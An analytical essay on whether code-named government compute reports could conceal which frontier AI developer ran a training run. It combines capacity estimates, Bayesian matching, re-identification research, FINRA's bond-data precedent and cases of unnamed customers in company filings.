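Developers rarely disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI has to infer the numbers. It begins by converting different chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. For a chip that doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, it uses the 16-bit figure. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

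Epoch AI combines company disclosures, press reports and other analysts' work with its own research on chip owners and data centers. When nobody has published a chip count, it estimates one from power or spending. The following calculations apply the same principle to the public figures above, but are simpler than Epoch AI's own models.

A firm's computing capacity can be estimated from its power capacity. New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts, or roughly 1.6 kilowatts each. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, puts Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 gigawatts in 2026. At New Carlisle's ratio, that is about 890,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 and 3.2 million in 2026. Both estimates could be too low, since many newer chips perform more operations per watt than the ones at New Carlisle.

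Outsiders can roughly estimate a firm's chip count from its spending. In June SpaceX was charging $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips. At the same price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 806,000. But newer chips cost more and are more powerful, and the price may have changed with the contract. So the actual number could be well below 806,000, even if the total computing power is higher than 806,000 of the June chips would provide.

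Each input in such a calculation is uncertain, so Epoch AI gives it a range of plausible values. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90 percent interval. If the ranges are right, the true number should fall within the interval nine times out of ten. Epoch AI admits that setting the ranges takes some guesswork.

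Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's spending is known to within a factor of 1.2 and the price of compute to within a factor of 1.5, both at 90 percent confidence. If the errors are independent and lognormally distributed (following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the resulting compute estimate is known to within a factor of exp(√((ln 1.2)² + (ln 1.5)²)), or about 1.56. A central estimate of one million H100-equivalents would have a 90 percent interval from about 640,000 to 1.56 million.

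Epoch AI considers its estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs the most uncertain. Outsiders know a fair amount about how many chips Google owns, but Google rents out many of them to other companies and uses others for its own products. Google decides DeepMind's share internally, and no contract or permit records it. In the invented example, a share known only to within a factor of two would widen the combined factor from 1.56 to about 2.3, giving an interval of roughly 440,000 to 2.3 million. Estimates for Meta's lab have a similar problem, since Meta also needs chips for its apps and advertising. So outsiders can best estimate the capacity of the firms that rent from cloud providers, which are also the firms that appear in those providers' reports.

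Even a poor capacity estimate would be good enough for K-17, because the estimate for SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers, would have to be more than five times too high before SpaceXAI dropped out of the candidate set. Capacity estimates exclude smaller firms, but they can't tell the five apart for a run of this size. They would begin to do so at around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, about what SpaceXAI's entire 2025 fleet could have produced in 90 days at 40 percent of its maximum speed.

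### The five developers side by side

The other fields of a record separate the five better than raw capacity does. The table leaves out many smaller suppliers and sites.

| Developer | Main providers | Main chip types | Some known sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU, Nvidia; some AMD | New Carlisle, Indiana; Memphis, Tennessee; planned or reported sites in Texas, New York, Louisiana, Kentucky and West Virginia |
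| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon | mostly Nvidia; some AMD | Abilene, Texas |
| Google DeepMind | Google | TPU | Google's own data centers; its share of each is mostly unknown |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta; also Google, Oracle, CoreWeave | mostly Nvidia; some AMD | New Albany, Ohio; Richland Parish, Louisiana |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Nvidia | Memphis, Tennessee |

A provider or chip type alone often matches several developers. Google supplies four of the five developers, and four use Nvidia chips. Even a state can match two. Texas matches Anthropic and OpenAI, Louisiana matches Anthropic and Meta, and Tennessee matches Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

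Combinations of provider, chip type and location are much more distinctive. In Abilene, OpenAI uses Nvidia chips provided by Oracle, while Anthropic's reported lease for Texas and Louisiana is for TPUs. Meta mostly uses Nvidia chips and leases its Louisiana campus from a joint venture it partly owns. Among the listed sites, only those in Memphis have two developers that share a provider, chip type and location. In May 2026, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, and Anthropic was about to start using chips there. A report would still distinguish the two developers if it showed whether SpaceX had trained the model itself or rented the chips to a customer.

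Records from ordinary cloud regions are harder to trace to a developer than records from these dedicated sites. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each run many data centers whose tenants are not publicly known, so a record from one of them could belong to either OpenAI or Anthropic. But a developer that wants 50,000 chips in one tightly connected cluster usually needs a building planned for the purpose, and outsiders watch those buildings most closely.

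## How a report without a name is matched to a firm

Most details in a nameless record, such as the provider or the chip type, fit several firms. A reader can still combine these clues by giving each firm a probability and adjusting it for each detail. This is Bayesian inference, and with only five candidate firms the calculation fits in a small spreadsheet.

### Five candidates and three details

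The reader starts with a probability for each firm, based on whatever was known before the record appeared. For each firm and each detail, the reader then estimates a likelihood, which is the probability that a large run by that firm would show that detail. Multiplying a firm's starting probability by all its likelihoods gives a score. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores turns them back into probabilities that add up to 1. For firm i and details d₁ to dₙ:

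P(i | d₁, …, dₙ) = P(i) × P(d₁ | i) × … × P(dₙ | i) / S

The vertical bar means "given," and S is the sum of the same product over all candidates.

Suppose a record shows the provider, the chip type and the quarter of the run, and could have come from any of five hypothetical firms. The FLOP figure doesn't narrow the list, because all five have enough chips for a run of this size. The reader initially considers the firms equally likely, so each starts with a probability of 0.2. The reader then uses outside information to estimate how likely each detail would be if a given firm had done the run. If 70 percent of firm A's known capacity comes from the provider in the record, the reader might set A's provider likelihood at 0.70. The reader can estimate the likelihood of the chip type from known chip orders, and that of the quarter from the release dates of each firm's models.

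| Firm | Start | Provider | Chip type | Quarter | Score | Final probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.06720 | 90.4% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.00240 | 3.2% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.00150 | 2.0% |
| D | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.00270 | 3.6% |
| E | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.00054 | 0.7% |

The probability that the report came from Firm A rises from 20 to 69 percent once the provider is known, to 80 percent with the chip type, and to about 90 percent with the quarter. Firms D and E are more likely than A to use this chip type, but they rent from this provider so rarely that this has little effect on the result.

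No firm's probability has dropped to zero, so a plain count would still give five candidates. Serjantov and Danezis explain why such counts mislead in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*. They describe a relay server for anonymous messages that always holds back a few messages at random. Anyone who ever used the server could have sent a given message, so the count of possible senders keeps growing, although senders from long ago are very unlikely. They propose entropy instead. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of candidates, which is the number of equally likely firms that would leave the reader just as uncertain. This number is 5 before the reader looks at any detail and about 1.55 after the three details, when 0.63 bits of entropy remain.

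The agency could try to protect A by removing details from the record:

| Details left in the record | Probability of A | Effective number of candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider, chip type, quarter | 90% | 1.55 |
| Provider, quarter | 85% | 1.8 |
| Chip type, quarter | 39% | 4.2 |
| Quarter | 35% | 4.7 |
| None | 20% | 5 |

Removing the provider from the report protects A's identity far more than removing the chip type, because A is the only one of the five firms that uses this provider for most of its runs. Removing the chip type as well lowers A's probability by only four more percentage points. An agency redacting records therefore needs to know how much each field separates the candidates, which depends on the same outside information a hostile reader would use.

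The likelihoods are guesses, but A remains the most likely firm even with fairly large errors. Halving A's provider likelihood to 0.35 still leaves A at 82 percent. If A starts at 10 percent and the others share the remaining 90 equally, A ends at 81. Leaving out a firm is a more serious error, because a sixth firm that fits the record as well as A would cut A's probability to about 47 percent. At frontier scale, few firms other than Microsoft and Amazon could be that sixth firm.

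### Details that overlap

The formula multiplies the likelihoods as if the details were independent for each firm. Often they aren't. If the provider in the example rents out only one type of chip, anyone who knows the provider already knows the chip type, and multiplying by both counts the same clue twice. The reader should then replace the separate chip likelihood with the probability of the chip type given both the firm and the provider:

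P(provider, chip | i) = P(provider | i) × P(chip | provider, i)

With only one chip type available, the last factor is 1 for every firm. A's probability is then 85 percent, the same as if the record had left out the chip type.

Overlap can also make a match stronger. Firm D rents from this provider for 5 percent of its runs and uses this chip type for 90 percent, but suppose it never does both in the same run. Its combined likelihood is then zero, which rules D out and raises the probability that the report is A's to 94 percent. Combinations can identify real developers just as well, as with OpenAI's use of Nvidia chips from Oracle in Abilene.

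### What researchers learned from data about people

Computer scientists developed this kind of matching on personal data. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, showed how patients in medical records without names could be identified by matching their ZIP code, birth date and sex to a voter list. Her list held 54,805 people. Five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birth dates allow 365,000 combinations, so many voters were likely to be the only person on the list with their combination.

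Sweeney estimated that these three details made 87 percent of the US population unique in the 1990 census, according to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. The share fell to 53 percent when the town replaced the ZIP code, and to 18 percent when the county did. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle repeated the study with 2000 census data and found that the ZIP code version made 63 percent unique.

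Both figures are lower than a simple calculation in bits would suggest. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook adds up the information in the three details and gets 29.7 bits, which would be enough to single out everyone in a country of fewer than 2^29 people. He notes that the sum assumes the details are independent. The sum is also an average, and people in crowded ZIP codes are harder to single out than it suggests.

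Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, extended the idea to records with many details, none of which identifies anyone by itself. Netflix had published about 100 million movie ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The paper's algorithm compares what an attacker knows about a subscriber with every record in the file, giving more weight to movies that few people rated. It reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations, so it gives no answer when two records fit almost equally well.

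Knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings was enough to identify 99 percent of the records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68 percent, and on average they reduced the uncertainty from 19 bits to around 3. A reader choosing among five AI developers starts with even less uncertainty, 2.3 bits, before looking at any details.

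Locations identify people just as easily. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, single out 95 percent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Being in a larger population protects people only slightly more. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* reports that three known points made 98 percent of people unique among 100,000 and 93 percent among a million. The share varies from place to place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points identified nearly 75 percent of phone users in Shenzhen and that further points raised this only to about 80 percent.

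A unique record can be matched to a name when someone finds the same combination of details in another source that gives the name. AI has made this search much cheaper. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose real identities were public. After direct identifiers were removed from their profiles, an AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of them, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. These users had never tried to hide, so the success rate would probably be lower for people who do. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents recovered 79.2 percent of identities in the Netflix ratings when the attacker knew the least, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method.

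For compute reports, AI agents would save the most work by gathering outside information. A person can run the formula for five firms in minutes, but reading every supplier's filings, permits and lease announcements takes weeks.

### Why large firms are harder to hide than people

*Anonymising Business Micro Data* (Lenz, Rosemann and colleagues, 2006) describes a German project to give researchers access to official records on individual firms. It lists several reasons why this is harder than with records on people. There are fewer firms than people, and a few firms are far larger than the rest. Surveys often include every large firm, so an outsider knows that a particular one must be in the file. Firms also have to publish a lot about themselves, and companies sell this information in convenient databases. Someone trying to identify a record usually has more to gain from a competitor's figures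 than from a stranger's personal data.

The project tested how well an outsider could match records without names to a commercial database. In German turnover tax data, the match succeeded for about 32 percent of the smallest firms and 80 percent of the largest. In a second test, the researchers searched a survey of firms' costs for 41 particular firms. They found 18 of the 26 with at least 250 employees, but only one of the 15 smaller ones.

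Many matches failed because the two sources had conflicting data. Almost a quarter of the firms in the tax data, for example, had a different industry code in the commercial database. Similar errors also protect AI developers, since an outsider may have the wrong provider for a site or an outdated start date for a contract. But the Netflix algorithm still worked when two of eight ratings were wrong, and a reader choosing among five candidates can tolerate more errors than one choosing among 480,000.

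By contrast, Breithaupt and Gottschalk (2025), in *Disclosure risk for firms in combined firm-datasets*, found only a small risk when they tried to re-identify firms in a German innovation survey that had already been anonymized for researchers. Adding information from the firms' websites raised the risk only slightly. The result is reassuring for ordinary firms and would probably also hold for most of a cloud company's customers, but it is weak evidence about the largest five firms in an industry. The European CASC project warned that turnover alone can identify a very large, well-known enterprise within its industry class.

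Statistical agencies have mostly responded by withholding such records. According to the American Statistical Association's *Business and Tax Data*, the United States has no public-use files of individual business records. In *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data*, Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2026) try to keep outsiders from working out a large business's figures too precisely. They don't try to hide that the business is in the data, because everyone knows that it is.

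### One code name over many reports

A developer that trains several large models will appear in several reports. If they all call it K-17, a reader can combine their evidence. The weakest record in the example shows only the quarter and leaves A at 35 percent. If five such reports carry the same code name, each from a different quarter, and the timing fits the five firms in the same proportions every time, A's probability rises to 54 percent after the second report, 71 after the third, 83 after the fourth and 91 after the fifth. Five reports that show only the quarter then identify A about as well as the full record did.

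In real reports, some quarters would fit another firm better than A, so it would take longer to reach 90 percent. Other details may add nothing when they repeat. If all five runs used the same cloud contract, for instance, the reader should count the provider only once. The dates are more useful because each run has its own, which the reader can compare with the release of a different model.

A reader who identifies the developer behind K-17 in one report can identify it in every other report under that code. The clue can come from outside the formula, such as a former employee mentioning that the run in Ohio ended in May. The reader then knows the size and timing of every run the developer has ever reported, including failed runs that never led to a product. Narayanan and Shmatikov describe the same effect for Netflix, where someone who knows a handful of a subscriber's ratings learns the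 complete list of movies that subscriber has rated.

The damage also extends to later reports. Narayanan and Shmatikov imagine a subscriber, Alice, who opens a new account under another name after someone exposes her movie history. If she mentions the same movies there, anyone with the old file can recognize her. A developer that gets a new code after a leak has a similar problem if it keeps training on the same chips with the same provider.

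### Matching several reports at once

Identifying one report can also help to identify others filed under different codes. Suppose five firms have each filed one report, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to assign the reports to the firms. Identifying one report leaves 24 ways, identifying a second leaves 6, and identifying a third leaves 2. Once a fourth is identified, the fifth must belong to the remaining firm, even if its own details reveal nothing. Serjantov and Danezis give this as another argument against counting candidates. In their example, an observer who learns that one of four people wrote to a certain recipient can conclude that a fifth person wrote to the other recipient.

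Elimination also works when the reader is not certain of a match. In the worked example, A fits the record 28 times as well as B (0.336 against 0.012). Suppose the reader also has a second record, which fits A and B equally well, and knows that each firm filed one of the two. On its own, the second record would give even odds. But if A filed the first, B must have filed the second, so the odds that B filed the second are also 28 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent. The reader can identify B because A's record was easy to identify, and B could not have prevented this.

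Gierlichs, Troncoso and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting a Combinatorial Approach Toward Measuring Anonymity*, measure the anonymity of a whole set of messages by the number of possible assignments, and show that this number falls when one person sends several messages. If the reader knows that three firms filed the five reports, two of them with two reports each, only 30 assignments remain instead of 120, because swapping two reports from the same firm gives the same assignment. The uncertainty falls from 6.9 bits to 4.9.

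Elimination works only if the reader knows who filed and how often. If A might have filed both reports in the two-firm example, identifying the first does not help identify the second. Reporting rules tend to reveal who filed and how often. Under the quarterly notices that BIS proposed in September 2024, for instance, a list of companies with large training plans would have been close to a list of filers. An agency could make elimination less reliable by releasing only a random sample of its records, but a sample from a file of perhaps ten records would be of little use.

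### Fresh codes, coarser ranges and delay

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has had to choose among the main countermeasures for a similar file, its data on corporate bond trades. In 2016 it proposed to give universities a version in which codes replaced the dealers' names (SEC, *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change*, 2016). Dealers objected that researchers could work out which dealer each code stood for, and then that dealer's trading strategies.

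FINRA tested this with one simple guess. For each newly issued bond, it assumed that the code with the most sales in the first 30 days belonged to the underwriting bank, whose name is public. The guess was right for about one bond in ten, and FINRA concluded that the underwriter's name alone was not enough to identify the dealers. But it scored each bond separately, even though each dealer kept the same code across thousands of bonds. If the wrong guesses scatter over many banks, a guess that is right one time in ten may be enough to reveal the name behind a code. FINRA also acknowledged that academics could buy data on insurance companies' bond trades, including the dealer's name and the date, amount and price of each trade.

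One of the dealers' associations suggested changing the codes with every data request. FINRA refused because a researcher who received data twice could not follow the same dealer from one dataset to the next. Instead, it gave each university its own codes, which makes it harder for two universities to combine their findings and easier to trace a leak. An authority that shares compute reports with several agencies could likewise give each agency its own codes.

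A fresh code for each compute report would stop readers from linking a developer's runs by code. It would not make a single report harder to identify, so A would still be at 90 percent in the worked example. It also fails when other fields link the reports. If only one customer rents 50,000 B200s from Corvane Cloud in Ohio, the reader can recognize its second report under any code. The authority also could no longer tell from the codes whether two runs just below a threshold belong to the same customer.

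How an agency generates the codes also matters. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* notes that a poor technique let outsiders recover the taxi IDs in published New York City trip data. If a provider computed K-17's code from the company name with a public formula, a reader could apply it to all thirteen plausible names and see which gives the same code. Random codes, or a formula with a secret key, avoid this.

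Coarser ranges weaken the clues. In the example, replacing the provider's name with "a large cloud company" would give every firm about the same provider likelihood and lower A's probability from 90 to 39 percent. The German project tried a strong form of this by sorting similar firms into groups and replacing each firm's figures with the group average. Successful matches in the tax data fell from 35 to 3 percent overall, and from 80 to 5 percent for the largest firms. The researchers considered the result safe but not useful enough for statistics.

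More recent work on financial texts shows that coarsening can hide a company's identity well. In a seminar abstract published by the Universidad de Chile, William Mullins of UC San Diego describes a method in which an AI model masks and paraphrases news articles until another model can no longer identify the company. Across more than 500,000 articles, models then named the right company no more often than by chance. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), the best of ten models included the disguised stock among its five guesses only 10.2 percent of the time. But coarsening cannot raise the effective number of candidates above the number of firms that train at frontier scale. With five AI developers, a reader who picks at random is right 20 percent of the time, and a list of five different guesses always includes the right firm.

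Masking identifying details can also make a report less informative. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had an AI model predict credit downgrades from transcripts of companies' calls with investors. Its predictions got worse after the researchers masked names, numbers and places. Leaving in the numbers, or the names of companies and executives, restored much more of the lost information than leaving in the places. Compute reports have a similar conflict, because the provider and the size of the run most help identify the firm and are also what an authority most wants to know.

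The dealers also wanted FINRA to group them by size or type instead of giving each a code. FINRA declined because researchers need to see how individual dealers behave. It left out other kinds of securities at first, partly because fewer dealers may account for most of the trading in them, which would make those dealers easier to identify. By that standard, data on frontier training runs would be poorly suited to release under code names, since only a handful of firms train at that scale.

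FINRA relied heavily on delay, raising the minimum age of the trades from 24 to 36 months. One of the associations asked for 48. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* (2016) accepted 36 months together with the codes and a contract that forbids universities to identify dealers or pass on the data. The other association warned that hackers or public-records requests to state universities could still expose the data.

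An old record is less valuable to a competitor, but delay makes the firm behind it easier to identify. By the time an agency releases the record, the developer has usually launched the model, and its suppliers have filed another year or two of reports. Suppose the record in the example shows only the chip type and the quarter, so that the reader gives A a probability of 39 percent when the run ends. A year later, the reader knows from model releases that the quarter fits A with a likelihood of 0.9 and each of the others with 0.1. This raises A's probability to 73 percent.

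Delay also can't protect a developer from the agency that collects the reports. Under the September 2024 proposal, the agency's staff would have known about a run before it began.

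## How often unnamed customers in company filings were identified

No government appears to have published compute reports under code names, so nobody can directly measure how often readers would identify the companies behind them. Company filings are the closest substitute. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, and the amount, but not the customer's name. Cloud and chip suppliers therefore report revenue from "Customer A" or "Customer B," and investors, reporters and rivals try to identify them.

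Like K-17's record, a filing's entry for an unnamed customer gives the supplier's name and a code for the customer, who is often one of the same few AI developers. The entry should be harder to match to a company, because it usually gives only a share of revenue and a period, with no site, chip type or FLOP figure. But thousands of people with money at stake read these filings, while a confidential compute report would have few readers unless it leaked.

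### Eighteen ties, seen from both sides

The most systematic evidence concerns a single developer. It is the comparison by Cape Fear Advisors of Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings, which covers 18 ties with suppliers, investors and landlords:

| Who names the other company | Ties | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia |
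| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave; a lessor's warrant |

The partners' filings name Anthropic in 8 of the 18 ties, and Anthropic's prospectus names the partner in 12. Taken together, these documents name at least one side in 16 ties. CoreWeave brings the total to 17, since it names Anthropic in press releases and an investor presentation, though not in its formal filings. In the remaining tie, a lessor reports a warrant (a right to buy shares) worth $1,128 million without naming the company that issued it.

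One commentator made the count, and some of the results depend on how they set it up. Nvidia is in the "only Anthropic" row because its only mention of Anthropic was in a quarterly report from November 2025, just before the period covered. If the period had started two months earlier, five ties would have had names on both sides instead of four. Several ties are investments or leases, and an investor's name doesn't show where a developer trains its models.

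A bigger problem is that the count can only include relationships that left some public trace. An Anthropic supplier that neither side had ever mentioned would be missing from the 18, so the true share of relationships with a public name is probably lower than 16 in 18.

The main rows are consistent with the companies' own documents. Anthropic and SpaceX name each other in their prospectuses, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, refers only to "a private company" in its second-quarter report. Cape Fear Advisors found in an earlier article that Nscale's September 18 registration statement includes its agreements with Anthropic.

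Partners seem more likely to name Anthropic when the contract is large relative to their revenue. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of seven supply contracts with each partner's yearly revenue. The contract equaled about 23 times revenue for Nscale, 63 percent for SpaceX, and 39 percent for both Akamai and Broadcom, and all four named Anthropic at least once in 2026. Google and Microsoft did not. Google's contract is worth about ten times as much per year as Akamai's but equals only 4.1 percent of Alphabet's revenue, and Microsoft's equals 2.1 percent of its revenue. Amazon was an exception, naming Anthropic even though its contract equals only 1.5 percent of its revenue.

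Seven contracts are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. The accounting test is also based on a share of revenue, so a giant cloud company can hide a very large customer more easily than a small provider can. The customer may still reveal the connection. In July 2026, Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic's two largest compute deals, with Google and Amazon, appeared in the suppliers' filings only inside larger totals. Three months later, Anthropic's prospectus named both suppliers and disclosed the minimum payments.

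Most of the 18 ties never had a code name, so the count mainly measures how much companies reveal about one another. Only a few partners described Anthropic without naming it. Broadcom's quarterly report, for example, refers to "our customer," but Broadcom had named Anthropic in a separate April filing. The two most informative cases are SpaceX and Alphabet.

### SpaceX's "Customer B"

SpaceX named Anthropic in a May 2026 filing, and articles such as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) spread the news the same day. On August 4, in its first quarterly report as a listed company, SpaceX used a code instead of the name, attributing 19.5 percent of its revenue to "Customer B." No SpaceX filing since the June prospectus has named Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

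About a day after the filing, on August 5, The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* observed that the figure for Customer B pointed to Anthropic. The arithmetic supports this. Customer B accounted for about $1.5 billion of SpaceX's $7.8 billion revenue for the quarter. Anthropic's contract began in May at a reduced fee, so it would have paid less than the $2.5 billion due for two months at the full price of $1.25 billion a month. Google, the other well-known compute customer, signed only in June and pays about $920 million a month. Even a full month of that would have been 12 percent of SpaceX's revenue for the quarter, less than Customer B's share.

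The next report, on October 22, used the same letter. Customer B accounted for 34.5 percent of $14.6 billion in quarterly revenue, or about $1.68 billion a month. That is more than Anthropic's June price but less than the $3.1 billion a month it had agreed to pay once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, as expected while capacity was still growing. Three full months of Google's payments would have made up only 19 percent of the revenue. Changing the letter would have done little to hide Anthropic's identity, since no other compute customer was known to pay nearly that much.

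On October 29, Bloomberg reported that Customer B was Anthropic. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the story, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment, and SpaceX did not respond. Cape Fear Advisors considers the connection "sound and short of certain," because the press report joined two filings that never refer to each other.

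Google's apparent absence from the list of large customers may also reveal a limit on how much it paid. *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that only one other customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue in the third quarter, at 16.6 percent. The article suggests that this customer may be several government agencies combined, since it had brought in about a fifth of revenue in 2025, before SpaceX signed either compute deal. If so, Google accounted for less than 10 percent of revenue, paying under about $490 million a month on average. That is roughly half its reported full rate, so its capacity was probably still being installed.

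### Alphabet's "private company"

An exact amount can identify an unnamed company, as one of Alphabet's disclosures shows, although it concerns an investment rather than a compute customer. In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet (2026) disclosed $20.0 billion of future funding commitments to "a private company," depending on operational and financial milestones through 2030. All such commitments together were only $1.1 billion at the end of 2025, so the new commitment dates from the first half of 2026.

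A reader who follows the news would have thought of Anthropic at once. In April, Google had pledged the company up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion tied to milestones, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). Both sources mention milestones, but one amount is $30 billion and the other is $20 billion. Alphabet may have paid another $10 billion by the end of June, or the terms may have changed. Anthropic's prospectus later provided a better match, showing $20 billion of potential financing from Google, according to Forlini.

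The press had connected Anthropic with Alphabet's unnamed investments even earlier. An April 30 article in Fortune (2026) attributed most of a $28.7 billion gain on Alphabet's holdings in private companies to Anthropic. Amazon had disclosed that it gained $16.8 billion from its own investment in Anthropic that quarter. Anyone who saw that disclosure could guess why Alphabet, with an estimated 14 percent stake in Anthropic, had also gained so much.

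### Oracle's $30 billion contract

On June 30, 2025, Oracle reported that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year, starting in its 2028 fiscal year. *Who Is Oracle's $30 Billion Mystery Customer?* (Jander, 2025) shows that the filing quoted what chief executive Safra Catz planned to tell colleagues later that day. The filing did not name the customer, location or type of chip, and Data Centre Review's *Oracle signs mystery cloud contract worth $30 billion* (2025) found no clues in it.

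But the amount was a clue, because Oracle's revenue in the previous year had been $57.4 billion and very few companies could have needed so much computing power from one supplier. Fierce Network's *Oracle poised for explosive growth with $30B cloud deal* proposed two candidates, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft already worked with Oracle and had more cloud orders than it could fill, while OpenAI was in a dispute with Microsoft and might have wanted another supplier. With two equally likely candidates, one bit of uncertainty remained.

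Three weeks later, on July 21, the Wall Street Journal reported that Oracle's unnamed customer was OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI announced an agreement with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity but did not give the price. Analysts soon treated the contract as OpenAI's. ABI Research's *Oracle’s US$30 Billion OpenAI Contract Set to Test Its AI Infrastructure Build-Out*, for example, also connected it to Stargate, the data center project that OpenAI and Oracle had announced in January.

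A careful reader could easily have ruled out OpenAI, the correct answer, because its annualized revenue in June 2025 was only about $10 billion, a third of the contract's annual cost. Excluding every firm that couldn't yet afford the payments would have left Microsoft. AI developers sign contracts on the expectation of growth and new investment, so their current finances are a poor basis for excluding them.

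Investors reacted to Oracle's contract before the customer was named. Oracle's shares rose almost 9 percent at one point on June 30 and closed 4 percent higher, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle wins cloud contract expected to generate $30B+ in annual revenue* (2025). Omitting the name did not conceal the contract's size, which was valuable news by itself.

### Broadcom's $10 billion customer

On September 4, 2025, Broadcom told investors on a call that a new customer had ordered $10 billion of AI hardware, but didn't name the customer. The next day, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported that insiders had identified it as OpenAI. This first identification was wrong, but it was a reasonable guess because OpenAI was already known to be designing a chip with Broadcom.

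The guess that OpenAI was Broadcom's $10 billion customer went uncorrected for more than five weeks. On October 13, the day the two companies announced a partnership on custom chips, Broadcom's president said the customer was not OpenAI, but he didn't say who it was (The Daily Upside's *Broadcom’s $10B Mystery Customer Underscores Ballooning AI Investments*). On December 11, chief executive Hock Tan told investors that it was Anthropic, which had since ordered another $11 billion of hardware (CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*).

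People had picked the wrong firm because they were looking for a company that was designing its own chip with Broadcom. Anthropic was buying Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps to make, so it didn't fit the usual idea of a Broadcom customer. Anthropic's announcement in late October that it would use up to a million TPUs was a useful clue.

The mistake shows that a missing name can leave real doubt, even among people who follow the industry closely. But the doubt was about which of the five leading developers had placed the order, and the actual customer was one of them. An equivalent compute report would probably have hidden the customer less well, because its chip type field would have shown TPUs, which pointed to Google or one of its few large TPU customers rather than OpenAI.

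### Nvidia's lettered customers

Nvidia's unnamed customers have attracted wide interest but have been harder to identify. In its report for the quarter that ended on July 27, 2025, Nvidia attributed 23 percent of its revenue to "Customer A" and 16 percent to "Customer B," or about $10.8 billion and $7.5 billion. Both are direct customers, meaning companies that Nvidia itself bills. Direct customers are often distributors or manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into servers. Cloud companies and AI developers can buy through them, so a direct customer's name may not reveal which AI company uses the chips.

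A chip that OpenAI uses may go from Nvidia to a server manufacturer and then to Oracle, which installs it and rents it to OpenAI. The manufacturer may supply several cloud companies, and OpenAI's chips may come through several manufacturers. Even proof that Customer A was a particular manufacturer would not show how many of its chips ended up with OpenAI. When a supplier's records list only an intermediary, a code name for that intermediary hides the user well.

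Compute reports could have the same gap if a reseller stood between the cloud company and the developer. But a training run is easier to trace than a stream of chips, because the whole run belongs to one developer and often takes place at a single site. Nvidia's kind of protection would also defeat the purpose of a know-your-customer rule, because it would hide the developer behind an intermediary.

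### Solved and unsolved cases

The table shows how long the five code names or omissions lasted:

| Unnamed company | First guesses | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX's Customer B | Anthropic, after 1 day | an anonymous source confirmed Anthropic after 86 days |
| Alphabet's private company | Anthropic, before the quarterly report | Anthropic's prospectus showed the same amount on October 26, 2026 |
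| Oracle's customer | Microsoft or OpenAI | the press named OpenAI after 21 days |
| Broadcom's customer | OpenAI, after 1 day (wrong) | Broadcom named Anthropic after 98 days |
| Nvidia's Customers A and B | server manufacturers or distributors | no confirmed names |

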